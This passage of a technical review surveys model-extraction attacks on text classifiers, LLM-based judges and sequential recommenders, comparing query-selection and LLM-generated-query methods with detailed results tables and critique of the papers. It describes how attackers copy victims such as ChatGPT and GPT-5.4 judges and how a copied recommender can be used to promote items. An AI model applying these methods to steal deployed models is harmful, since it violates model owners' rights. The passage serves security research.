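Averaged over the 15 combinations of task and budget, K-center beat random selection by 2.1 points and uncertainty beat it by 1.9. Individual differences in the table are less reliable. For example, random selection on IMDb did 4 points worse with 20,000 queries than with 15,000, which must be mostly chance. But the two rules beat random selection in 28 of 30 comparisons, so a small advantage is probably real.

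The choice of pool mattered more. Sending all 89,000 sentences gave 86.2% agreement on MR, 86.4% on IMDb and 90.1% on AG News, while sending 100,000 strings of random words gave 75.8%, 53.2% and 35.5%. Pal and colleagues explain that the victim models rarely assigned some labels to random inputs, so the surrogates never learned to recognise those classes.

### Thirty harmless sentences for every hateful one

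Real sentences can also produce unbalanced labels. When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate-speech classifier, one label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. The common label was presumably "not hateful", since encyclopedias contain little hate speech. At that ratio, a batch of 191 queries has about six examples of the rarer class, and a surrogate can match 97% of its training labels by always predicting the common one.

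With 191 random sentences, the surrogates seem to have given every text the same label. They agreed with the victim on 45.2% of test texts and had an accuracy of 50.0% in all ten runs, exactly as a model that always gives the same label would. Since there are only two classes, always giving the other label would have produced 54.8% agreement.

Choosing sentences by uncertainty is unreliable at this budget, because a surrogate trained on very few examples of a class can't identify which sentences might belong to it. With 191 queries, the uncertainty rule reached 53.2% agreement on average, slightly below the 54.8% from always giving the same answer, although its best run reached 68.6%.

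### Filtering by topic before sending anything

The method that Dai and colleagues propose, MeaeQ, makes its whole selection before the first query. It starts with a public inference model, a version of the language model BART trained on MNLI. The attacker writes a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." The inference model then estimates, for each sentence $x$ in the pool, the probability that $x$ entails the description $h$. The filter keeps the sentences that reach a threshold of 0.95:

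$$P_h=\{x\in P:\;p_{\text{entail}}(x,h)\ge 0.95\}.$$

Many of these sentences are nearly the same. Ideally, the attacker would choose the $B$ sentences with the greatest total distance between them, but that problem is NP-hard. Dai and colleagues approximate it by grouping the sentences into $B$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together. From each cluster $C_i$ with centre $c_i$, the attacker sends the sentence whose embedding $v_x$ is closest to the centre:

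$$x_i=\arg\min_{x\in C_i}\left(1-\frac{v_x\cdot c_i}{\lVert v_x\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so only their directions matter. The invented example below uses two-dimensional embeddings of equal length, so an angle is enough to describe each one. The attacker wants to copy a film-review classifier and can make only two queries.

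| Sentence | Probability of entailment | Angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic called the film a masterpiece. | 0.99 | 10° | cluster 1 |
| One reviewer praised the photography. | 0.97 | 14° | cluster 1, **sent** |
| Reviewers admired the lead performance. | 0.96 | 24° | cluster 1 |
| The critic found the plot dull. | 0.98 | 66° | cluster 2 |
| One reviewer called the film slow. | 0.97 | 72° | cluster 2, **sent** |
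| Most reviewers disliked the ending. | 0.96 | 84° | cluster 2 |
| The crew filmed on the Danube. | 0.62 | – | discarded |
| The ship left port in 1917. | 0.01 | – | discarded |

The cluster centres lie at about 16° and 74°, and the nearest sentence to each is 2° away. The victim would receive one favourable and one unfavourable sentence. The method doesn't use the victim's labels, so it can't guarantee this balance, but spreading the queries out makes it more likely.

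### Results with a few hundred queries

Dai and colleagues used BERT-base for both the victim and the surrogate. The victim returned hard labels. They selected queries from a large Wikipedia collection and ran each setting ten times. Their comparison includes random selection in a single batch, random selection in several rounds, and the uncertainty rule from ActiveThief. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of agreement across runs.

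| Task | Queries | Random | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 2.4 | 53.2 ± 7.7 | 75.8 ± 4.5 |
| Hate speech | 382 | 45.1 ± 0.1 | 46.0 ± 3.5 | 67.1 ± 7.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 51.0 ± 9.2 | 78.7 ± 6.4 | 81.0 ± 2.6 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 ± 7.7 | 73.9 ± 6.9 | 74.1 ± 8.1 | 82.5 ± 3.6 |
| SST-2 | 335 | 76.6 ± 6.4 | 81.6 ± 4.2 | 78.5 ± 7.6 | 84.5 ± 2.4 |
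| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6 ± 8.0 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 82.8 ± 5.2 | 86.5 ± 1.5 |
| IMDb | 120 | 53.4 ± 3.8 | 55.2 ± 4.5 | 56.3 ± 4.4 | 65.3 ± 9.1 |
| IMDb | 200 | 59.8 ± 7.8 | 59.0 ± 7.5 | 62.1 ± 8.2 | 73.4 ± 4.9 |
| IMDb | 320 | 63.2 ± 8.0 | 59.8 ± 6.0 | 72.6 ± 5.5 | 79.9 ± 2.0 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.1 ± 2.7 | 76.3 ± 7.4 | 81.9 ± 3.3 |
| AG News | 600 | 74.0 ± 10.4 | 82.4 ± 3.8 | 83.0 ± 3.7 | 84.5 ± 1.7 |
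| AG News | 960 | 82.3 ± 3.0 | 80.0 ± 2.2 | 84.0 ± 0.9 | 85.3 ± 1.8 |

MeaeQ has the highest average in every row. Its largest advantage is on hate speech, where it led the uncertainty rule by 22.6 points with 191 queries. With 574 queries, the lead was only 2.3 points, so the rounds eventually yielded enough examples of the rarer class. On AG News, the advantage over the next best method never exceeded 1.5 points. Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia sentences already read like news, so the filter makes little difference.

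The uncertainty rule looks less impressive when compared with random selection in rounds. It was clearly better on hate speech and, with 320 queries, on IMDb, but level or slightly behind on SST-2. Some of the benefit of working in rounds may therefore come from the repeated training rather than the choice of sentences, although the large standard deviations make this hard to determine.

Dai and colleagues removed the filter and the clustering one at a time on SST-2 to see what each contributes. Removing the filter lowered agreement at every budget, while removing the clustering mattered mainly at the smallest budgets. Each query needs its own cluster, so as the budget approaches the number of sentences that passed the filter, the clusters shrink to single sentences and clustering no longer affects which sentences are selected.

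Most of the sentences that passed the hate-speech filter discuss hatred rather than express it. One, for example, summarises the antisemitic views of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. "Antisemitic", "nazi" and "racist" were among the most common words in the selected text. These sentences were evidently close enough to hate speech for the surrogate to learn to distinguish the labels.

### A better pool can replace a better choice

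Dai and colleagues also attacked the IMDb classifier with random sentences from three collections. Those results are useful to compare with MeaeQ's results on Wikipedia.

| Source of queries | 120 queries | 200 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 53.4 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Wikipedia, MeaeQ | 65.3 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| SST-2 film reviews, random | 70.8 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| IMDb training reviews, random | 75.5 | 80.0 | 84.7 |

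Random sentences from other film reviews did better than MeaeQ's Wikipedia sentences at the smallest budget and about as well with 200 queries, so an attacker who can find ordinary film reviews may not need a clever selection method. With 320 queries, random Wikipedia sentences gave 21.5 points less agreement than the reviews in the last row. Using those reviews is less realistic because the victim had trained on them, but the gap shows how much the wrong kind of text can reduce agreement.

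This also affects how to read *Marich*, an attack that draws on text much closer to the victim's. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, copied a BERT classifier for BBC news topics by choosing queries from AG News. The victim returned hard labels. Each round narrows down the pool in three steps:

- It takes the $B$ articles with the highest entropy under the current surrogate.
- It computes the gradient of that entropy, $\nabla_x H(x)$, for each article, groups the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keeps the articles nearest the cluster centres.
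- It finds the already labelled articles on which the surrogate still differs most from the victim, and keeps the candidates closest to those.

The attacker uses the gradient only to sort existing articles, so it doesn't have to round anything back into words. In the last step, the attacker tries to send articles on which the two models disagree. It can't know the victim's label for an article before sending it, so it uses known disagreements on similar articles as a guide.

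Karmakar and Basu give two sets of results for this attack. In the body of their paper, the surrogate reaches 85.5% accuracy after 474 queries, compared with 79.3% for the best of five simpler rules. Their results table gives 87.0% and 76.4% after 1,070 queries. The victim's accuracy was 98.7%. Both advantages are larger than most of those in the ActiveThief table, but they come from one text task.

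Dai and colleagues object that using one news collection to copy a classifier trained on another assumes the attacker knows what the private data looked like. The objection seems too strong for a news service, since any customer would know it handles news. But it is a good reason not to compare these percentages with results from a Wikipedia pool.

In *Query-efficient model extraction for text classification model in a hard label setting*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2023) select sentences by combining sampling for variety of meaning with an uncertainty rule that balances the classes. They then fine-tune a BERT surrogate on the victim's hard labels. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods with fewer queries, whether or not the victim had the surrogate's architecture.

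### ChatGPT as the hate-speech classifier

Dai and colleagues also replaced the BERT victim with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), instructed to label numbered lists of sentences as hateful or not. ChatGPT had 83.3% accuracy on the test set. The attacker sent it about 1,531 sentences and trained four different surrogates. The figures below show how often two of them agreed with ChatGPT.

| Selection | GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) |
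|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.7 | 59.8 |
| Random, in rounds | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Uncertainty | 43.9 | 76.6 |
| MeaeQ | 79.5 | 85.4 |

The GPT-2 surrogate trained on random sentences apparently gave nearly every text the same label, even with eight times as many queries as in the smallest BERT attack. The uncertainty rule worked with RoBERTa-large but not with GPT-2, which fits the idea that a surrogate has to be reasonably good before its uncertainty is informative. These results are the best of ten runs for each method, so a typical attack would do worse. ChatGPT had no private training data for this task, so the trial is better evidence of whether the selection method works on another type of model than of whether an attacker could steal a specialised classifier.

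### When careful selection stops paying

Selection rules must converge at large budgets, because they all choose the same queries once the attacker can send the whole pool. On text, the advantage of selection over random sampling can become unimportant well before that. Krishna and colleagues' large batch of random Wikipedia sentences had already left little room for improvement on SST-2. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) shows a similar convergence for models that classify the nodes of a network. Selection by clustering covered more classes than random selection at small budgets, but both approached full coverage as the budget grew.

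The surrogate's starting point also matters. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, trained small classifiers to imitate the labels of Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters. They work at the US Federal Reserve and were trying to save computing costs, not to steal a model, but the method is much the same. It draws texts at random and accepts each one with probability

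$$1-\max_k q_k(x),$$

so a text that the student rates 95% likely to belong to one class has a 5% chance of selection.

On 125,179 public comments, a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, needed 875 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 2,075 under random selection. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, typically needed only 10% to 20% fewer labels than under random selection, an estimate based on single runs. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that such models are overconfident, which makes their uncertainty a poor guide for selection, and that they already learn well from random samples. In this study, the pool consisted of the texts to be classified. An attacker with a poorly matched pool may gain more from selection, as the hate-speech results suggest.

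Selecting text by uncertainty can even work worse than selecting it at random. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) studied ordinary data labelling in which only about 1% of the pool belonged to the class of interest. Each classifier started with 50 examples of that class and 50 others, then received ten batches of 100. On AG News, uncertainty selection gave an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for random selection. On hate speech against religious groups, it gave only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for random selection.

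They then restricted the initial hateful examples to comments about Muslims. The final classifier found 17% of the hate speech against other religious groups with random selection and 2% with the uncertainty rule. The rule never selected the unfamiliar kinds of hate speech for labelling because the classifier labelled them harmless with high confidence. A method that selects the texts least similar to those already labelled, without using the classifier's predictions, reached 55%.

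MeaeQ might have a similar weakness because its filter depends on one description of the task. A filter that mostly finds passages about Nazism and racism could produce a surrogate that misses other kinds of hate speech, and average agreement wouldn't necessarily reveal the gap. Silcock and Löwe recommend checking which parts of a rare class a classifier finds. The extraction experiments did not include this check.

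Recent papers that rerun ActiveThief provide little evidence about how well it works on text. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) applies both of its rules to classifiers of indoor photographs, mainly to check that large pre-trained models remain easier to copy than older ones. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) includes text tasks but runs ActiveThief only on a table of census incomes. *Let Them Steal* (2026) studies large language models and uses selection from a fixed pool as a secondary comparison. Its main attacker builds each new question from names in the victim's previous answer.

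### When the pool contains nothing suitable

A selection rule can't find text that isn't in the pool. Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts nurses' shorthand notes by urgency. Wikipedia covers the same illnesses but may have no sentences written like those notes. The filter would then reject almost everything or, with a lower threshold, accept sentences that share little with the notes except their subject. The victim would still label these sentences, but the surrogate wouldn't learn the abbreviations that decisions about real notes depend on.

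Tasks with two inputs, such as MNLI, are difficult for a different reason. A collection of single sentences doesn't contain suitable pairs, so an attacker has to construct at least part of the query, as Krishna and colleagues did, and could use a language model to write it.

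## Experiments with newly written text

An attacker who can't find suitable sentences can edit a few that already fit the task or have a language model write new ones. Researchers tried editing first, in work on active learning rather than attacks.

### Editing sentences one word at a time

In *Textual Membership Queries* (2018), Zarecki and Markovitch wanted to reduce the amount of text that people have to label by hand. People can't answer a membership query that makes no sense to them. An early experiment with handwritten digits combined two digits into a new image, which people often couldn't recognise. Zarecki and Markovitch therefore edited the sentence rather than the numbers that represent it, to keep every query readable.

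Their method starts with a few labelled sentences. It marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence and finds the ten words nearest to each, using word embeddings that place words with similar grammatical roles close together. In "I want to pet this cat", for example, "dog" can replace "cat" but "book" can't. The method discards replacements that would change the sentence's grammatical structure and keeps the rest as possible edits.

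The method then uses the classifier in training to search through these edits. Hill climbing tries every edit, keeps the one that makes the classifier least certain, and repeats this on the new sentence. Beam search keeps several of the best sentences at each step instead of one. The invented example below shows two steps of hill climbing, with uncertainty measured by entropy.

| Step | Sentence | Rated positive | Entropy |
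|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A moving story with superb acting | 95% | 0.20 |
| 1 | A moving story with adequate acting | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | A slow story with adequate acting | 58% | 0.68 |

This sentence has four replaceable words, so each step has at most 40 possible edits. An attacker could run all of them through the surrogate and send only the final sentence to the victim. Unlike HotFlip, the method needs no gradient, so it works with any type of classifier.

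Zarecki and Markovitch tested it on three sentiment tasks, one hate-speech task, and one that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones. They started with ten labelled sentences, generated new ones in groups of 20, and requested labels for the five most informative in each group. Having people label new sentences in every run would have taken too much work, so they used classifiers trained on the full datasets to supply the labels. These classifiers had accuracies between 86.2% and 94.5%. The experiment was therefore quite close to model extraction, although it measured the new classifier's accuracy and not its agreement with the classifier that supplied the labels.

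Both kinds of search did better than random edits and significantly better than replacing words with synonyms. On some tasks they were competitive with randomly chosen real sentences. Zarecki and Markovitch also tried training a small text generator on the ten starting sentences, but it produced fragments such as "x this film."

A separate test measured how often editing changed a sentence's label. The guided search changed it most often, followed by a series of random edits and then single random edits. Such changes could help an attacker, because two nearly identical sentences with opposite labels show which words the victim model's answer depends on. Replacing words with synonyms rarely changes the label.

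The edited sentences keep much of the originals' structure, so a small starting set limits their variety. The attacker also needs a source of starting sentences.

### Requesting examples of each class

A large language model can write all of the text. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write film reviews and news articles, then used these to copy classifiers for both kinds of text. The attacker in their study knows the class names but has no real examples.

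The attacker first asks the language model for examples that show the key features of each class, such as positive reviews, and sends them to the victim. If the victim puts an example in a different class from the one requested, the attacker discards it. This is an odd choice, because the attacker has already used a query on each discarded example. Most extraction attacks would keep the example and train the surrogate on the victim's label. Ye and colleagues argue correctly that discarding examples leaves traces of the victim's biases in the data, but the surrogate is never trained on the clearest examples of those biases.

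The remaining examples tend to be too typical. A language model asked for a negative review will usually write a plainly negative one, while many real reviews are mixed. In the second step, the attacker looks for examples closer to the victim's decision boundary, where its label changes. The attacker picks an example from each class, makes several copies with a little random noise added, and sends them to the victim. If they all keep their label, the attacker adds them to the collection and tries again with more noise. When any copy changes class, the attacker discards that round's copies and stops, so every added example is on the same side of the boundary as the original.

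The third step removes outliers. For each class $i$, the attacker averages the victim's output probabilities over all the examples in that class to get a class centre $c_i$. The attacker then measures how far each example $x$ from another class lies from that centre:

$$d_i(x)=\lVert f(x)-c_i\rVert_2 .$$

If this distance is more than three standard deviations from the average for the example's own class, the attacker removes the example.

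Suppose the centre of the positive class is 90% positive and 10% negative. A typical negative review, which the victim rates 10% positive, is 1.13 away from this centre. A doubtful one, rated 45% positive, is 0.64 away. If the distances for negative reviews average 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the filter removes the doubtful review. This seems to work against the second step, which was meant to collect examples near the boundary.

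With hard labels, the filter has no effect, because every example in a class has the same output and therefore the same distance. Ye and colleagues nevertheless describe the hard-label version of the attack as equivalent.

They also offer a proof that the filter brings the generated examples closer to the victim's training data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the proof doesn't account for training data that resembles the removed examples. The filtered collection would give such data a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The experiments don't test the filter separately, so it's unclear whether it helps.

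### How good the copies were

The victim models were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. One classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, with 86.7% accuracy. The other sorted BBC news items into five topics, with 95.5% accuracy.

Ye and colleagues compared the generated texts with the victim's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have, and with articles made of random words that the victim labelled. The table shows the resulting surrogates' scores, averaged over three runs.

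| Surrogate's training texts | IMDb accuracy | IMDb agreement | BBCNews accuracy | BBCNews agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training data | 85.5 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Generated texts | 80.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| Random words | 62.4 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

On both tasks, the generated texts closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap between random words and real data. When Google's Gemini wrote the reviews instead, the IMDb surrogate reached 80.2% accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on a single language model.

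Random words worked much worse here than in Krishna and colleagues' SST-2 experiment. Their surrogate started from BERT, whereas an LSTM usually starts with little or no knowledge of language, as the ActiveThief surrogates did.

Ye and colleagues didn't compare the generated texts with sentences selected from a public collection, although they cite MeaeQ. Their results show that generated text is much better than random words, but not whether it is better than well-chosen existing text.

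They also varied the number of generated examples per class.

| Task | Examples per class | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 50 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| IMDb | 100 | 77.9 | 80.3 |
| IMDb | 150 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| IMDb | 200 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| BBCNews | 150 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| BBCNews | 200 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| BBCNews | 250 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| BBCNews | 300 | 89.6 | 90.1 |

The gains shrank as the number of examples per class grew. On BBCNews, going from 150 to 250 examples raised accuracy by 7.5 points, but another 50 added only 0.2.

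The agreement figures for IMDb are inconsistent. In the main results, the surrogate has 80.6% accuracy and 86.7% agreement, but in the test with 200 examples per class, it has the same accuracy and only 81.6% agreement. According to the appendix, the main IMDb result used 100 examples per class, but the surrogate trained on 100 had 77.9% accuracy. The 86.7% figure is also the victim's accuracy, so it may be a copying error.

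The difference matters to an attacker who wants a faithful copy. A surrogate that agrees with the victim on 86.7% of reviews repeats about 73% of the victim's mistakes, while one that agrees on 81.6% repeats only about 54%.

### What noise means for words

The boundary step made a large difference in a test with 100 generated examples per class on IMDb and 200 on BBCNews.

| Training texts | IMDb accuracy | IMDb agreement | BBCNews accuracy | BBCNews agreement |
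|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated examples only | 72.8 | 71.4 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| With noisy copies added | 77.9 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

It is not clear what this step does to a text. Ye and colleagues define it as adding Gaussian noise, or random numbers, to the values in the input. This makes sense for an image, but a review consists of words. The paper, its appendix and the online description of the code released with *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* don't explain what noise means for text.

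The attacker may add noise to the embeddings and then round each one to the nearest word, which would cause the same problems as in the gradient methods. The altered embeddings may instead go straight into the victim, which an attacker who can only submit text couldn't do. "Noise" could also mean replacing words at random. The paper doesn't define the term, so other researchers can't tell from it whether the step would work through an ordinary text interface.

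The reason for the improvement is also uncertain, because the step greatly enlarges the training set. According to the appendix, it added 1,000 copies per class on IMDb and 2,000 on BBCNews. More varied training data may have improved the surrogate, whether or not the copies were near the boundary. A test with the same number of randomly altered copies would have helped to separate the two effects.

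The copies also use up most of the query budget. The appendix figures imply at least 2,200 queries on IMDb and 11,000 on BBCNews, not counting discarded examples. On IMDb, using more reviews instead of copies might have taken fewer queries. Fifty reviews per class with noisy copies gave 71.3% accuracy and 73.6% agreement, about the same as 100 per class without copies. The copies were more useful on BBCNews, where 150 articles per class with copies gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for 200 per class without.

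### Whether the language model had seen the test data

The IMDb reviews and BBC news items are public, so GPT-4's training data may include them, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If it includes the test reviews, GPT-4 might have generated new ones that resemble them, and the surrogate's score would then overstate how well the attack works on private data.

Researchers tested the attack on unseen data by building a new collection of cat, dog and bird pictures from videos, some of which they recorded themselves. On these pictures, the surrogate reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement with its victim. But the collection contains only images, and a different generator produced the attacker's training examples, so the result doesn't establish whether the attack works on unseen text. A stronger test would use reviews published after the language model's training ended.

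The language model's exposure to film reviews in general isn't a flaw in the experiment, because the attack relies on the model's ability to imitate such texts. It is unclear how far the results extend to text that is rarely public, such as nurses' shorthand notes, because neither of the two text tasks was that specialised. A language model could probably produce text closer to those notes than Wikipedia sentences are.

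### Finding out what the labels mean

Asking for examples of each class works only if the attacker knows what the classes are. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) study undocumented classifiers that return only a label such as "0" or "1". They do this for auditing and don't train a surrogate, but an attacker could use the same approach to learn what the classes are, and would collect labelled sentences in the process.

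The method takes words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, starting with general words and moving to more specific ones. A language model writes a sentence for each word, and the classifier labels the sentence, so nobody has to specify a class in advance.

When a label turns up too rarely, the method tries words related to those that produced it and paraphrases the sentences that received it. It also uses an existing collection of harmful sentences, because language models tend not to write toxic text. An attacker who wanted to copy a hate-speech classifier with generated text would probably have the same problem.

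Unlike Ye and colleagues, Du and colleagues define what noise means for text. An encoder turns a sentence $x$ into a grid of embeddings, the method adds noise $\delta$ to the grid, and a decoder writes a new sentence from the result:

$$x'=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2 I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. The encoder and decoder belong to a model trained to paraphrase, so the result is normally a readable sentence. This avoids rounding each embedding to its nearest word, and the classifier receives only text.

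A binary search then finds the largest $\alpha$ at which most of the new versions, for example 70%, keep the original label. This resembles the boundary step of Ye and colleagues, but it can take many queries. Narrowing the search range from between 0 and 1 to a width below 0.001 takes ten rounds. With 20 new versions per round, that is 200 queries for a single starting sentence.

Du and colleagues prefer sentences that tolerate a lot of noise and lie close to the average embedding for their label and far from the averages for other labels. These are the most typical sentences, while Ye and colleagues looked for less typical ones. Typical sentences make sense for explaining a label, but a surrogate trained only on them would learn little about difficult cases.

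The experiments tested the method on five classifiers, with 100 new sentences generated per label. The average share that received the intended label ranged from 86.6% for a five-level sentiment classifier to 96.0% for a spam filter. These figures measure how well the sentences fit their labels, not how accurate a surrogate trained on them would be.

A language model then proposed short descriptions of each label, and an inference model checked how many of the chosen sentences supported each description. This worked well for emotions; the description for "joy", for example, was "joy, cheerfulness". It worked poorly for some other tasks. The description for non-spam messages was "brightness, cleanliness", and for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a language model's restrictions) it was "fulfillment, prerequisites". An attacker couldn't use those descriptions to request suitable examples.

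Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical and those with label 1 mostly favourable, which suggests that it classifies sentiment. They also compared these sentences with those generated for the five known classifiers. The closest match for label 0 was "very negative", with a similarity of 0.36, but non-spam messages scored 0.31. The sentences themselves are therefore better evidence of what the classifier does than the similarity scores.

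### Copying a language model that grades answers

Companies and researchers also use large language models as judges, which read a question and an answer and return a score. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats such a judge as the victim. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 is in effect a classifier with ten ordered classes.

Each query consists of a question and an answer for the judge to grade. The attacker takes the question from a public collection of instructions, so only the answer is new. For every question, three models drawn at random from a group of 25 each write one answer. The group includes small and large models, so the answers vary in quality. If one strong model wrote them all, the judge might give nearly every answer a high score, and the surrogate would learn little about low scores.

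The attacker then chooses which questions to use, together with their answers, according to three signals:

- how much the text differs from what the attacker has already sent
- how uncertain the surrogate is about the scores
- whether the surrogate shows common biases of language-model judges, such as giving a higher score when a meaningless introduction makes an answer longer, or changing its preference when two answers swap places

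The attacker runs all of these checks on their own machine. In the tests, the attacker began with 80 random questions and then repeatedly chose the best 20 out of 100. A budget of 600 queries covers 200 questions with three answers each.

The attack also gets extra training examples from the scores. If three answers receive 8, 5 and 5, the attacker knows that the first beats the other two, which tie. The surrogate can then learn to compare two answers and to rank three without further queries. When Sun and colleagues checked several large judges, comparisons and rankings derived from scores matched those the judges gave directly about 89% of the time.

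The table shows how often a surrogate with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the victim, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on questions from Alpaca, one of the public collections. Sun and colleagues call this agreement "accuracy". The simple attack in the first row sends random inputs and requests scores, comparisons and rankings separately.

| Attack | Exact score | Score within one point | Better of two answers | Ranking of three |
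|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 25.0 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| JudgeStealer, random choice of questions | 37.4 | 57.2 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| JudgeStealer, no final joint training | 27.3 | 49.6 | 76.1 | 59.6 |
| JudgeStealer, complete | 38.3 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 63.5 |

Choosing the questions carefully added less than 2 points on any measure. The final round of training, which combines scores, comparisons and rankings, mattered far more for reproducing the scores. Careful choice helped more with questions from the other collection, GPT4All, raising agreement on the better of two answers from 74.0% to 78.3%.

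The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 73.3% for scoring. This figure comes from a test against DeepSeek V4 Pro in which a surrogate's score counted as correct if it was within one point of the victim's. The surrogate gave exactly the same score in 54.0% of cases.

Using a larger surrogate helped more than using better questions. On Alpaca, a surrogate with 32 billion parameters came within one point of GPT-5.4's score 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% for one with 1.7 billion. Sun and colleagues used 25 models to write the answers and didn't test fewer, so it is unknown how much using that many helps.

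## Experiments on recommenders and categorical tables

Film services and online shops often use a sequential recommender, a model that takes the list of items a user has viewed and predicts the next one. Its input is discrete, like a sentence, because each item is an entry in a catalogue. But the attacker has no equivalent of Wikipedia to take queries from, because an item number such as 2,071 is specific to one shop's catalogue. The attacker also has no equivalent of BERT, already trained on the right catalogue, to use as a starting point for the surrogate.

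### Building histories from the victim's recommendations

In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) use the victim's output to build the next input. The attacker sends a history containing one random item, picks an item from the returned list, adds it to the history and sends the longer history. The example below shows four steps with invented recommendations.

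| Step | History sent | Top of the returned list | Film the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alien | Aliens, The Terminator, Blade Runner | Blade Runner |
| 2 | Alien, Blade Runner | Brazil, Aliens, Total Recall | Brazil |
| 3 | Alien, Blade Runner, Brazil | Delicatessen, Twelve Monkeys, Aliens | Twelve Monkeys |
| 4 | Alien, Blade Runner, Brazil, Twelve Monkeys | Seven, Delicatessen, Fargo | Seven |

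The result looks like the history of someone who enjoys dark science fiction, although the attacker knew nothing about the films. Each step also gives a training example, which pairs a history with the victim's list for it. The attacker picks at random from the whole list (100 items in the experiments) so that the histories vary.

The victim returns a ranking without probabilities, so the surrogate trains on the order of the items. Let $s_i$ be the surrogate's score for the item in place $i$ of the victim's list, and $n_i$ its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss for a list of $k$ items is

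$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\,s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,n_i-s_i+\lambda_2).$$

The first term is zero only if the surrogate scores each listed item at least $\lambda_1$ higher than the next one. With $\lambda_1=0.5$, scores of 2.0 for "Aliens" and 1.8 for "The Terminator" add a penalty of 0.3, while 2.0 and 1.4 add none. The second term trains the surrogate to score the listed items above random ones.

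Yue and colleagues tested three types of recommender on 3,416 films from MovieLens, 13,046 games from Steam and 54,542 beauty products from Amazon. They measured agreement as the fraction of the victim's top ten items that were also in the surrogate's top ten. With 5,000 histories, average agreement was 0.574, compared with 0.452 for histories made of random items. Random histories did better in only one of the nine cases.

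Random histories were still good enough to make a useful recommender. When the victim was NARM, a recommender trained on films, the surrogate built from random histories ranked the user's actual next film in its top ten of 101 candidates for 80.9% of users, compared with 82.0% for the victim. But the two models' top tens overlapped by only 0.605, so realistic histories would help an attacker who needs a faithful copy more than one who only wants recommendations.

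The budget of 5,000 counts whole histories, but the attacker needs a new list after every item. With histories of 200 films, the attack therefore takes about a million requests. For games and beauty products, where histories have 50 items, it takes about 250,000.

An attacker can then use the surrogate to promote an item by adding other items to a user's history, for example through malware. As with text, the search for those items produces a shifted embedding that must be rounded to a real item, so Yue and colleagues take the ten nearest items and keep the one that works best on the surrogate. On Steam, adding two games raised the average ranking score of the promoted game from 0.070 to 0.381, where 1 means first place for every user.

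### A language model as the customer

People don't choose films at random from a list of 100, so *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the next item. Ye and colleagues had a language model write whole reviews, but this one only picks from the victim's list. Its prompt contains that list and the first and last few items of the history. Once the history is long enough, the model also summarises the imaginary customer's tastes, and its later choices have to fit that summary.

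The method also corrects two biases. The language model tends to choose items near the top of a list. In a test with 100 unrelated products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions, so the method shuffles each list before giving it to the model. The victim's lists also leave out much of the catalogue, so the method adds random histories until they cover an expected 90% of all items. This takes about $2.3N$ random draws for a catalogue of $N$ items, or roughly 126,000 for the beauty products. If each history has 50 items, as in the earlier study, these draws fill about half of the 5,000 histories.

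The table shows agreement in the top ten, averaged over the same three types of recommender. "Games" is a second Amazon collection. The "language model alone" column leaves out the random histories. The last column is for surrogates trained on a limited sample of the victim's real data.

| Data | Random histories | 2021 method | Language model alone | Complete LLM4MEA | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
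| Beauty products | 0.656 | 0.387 | 0.436 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Games | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.595 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Steam | 0.665 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.784 |

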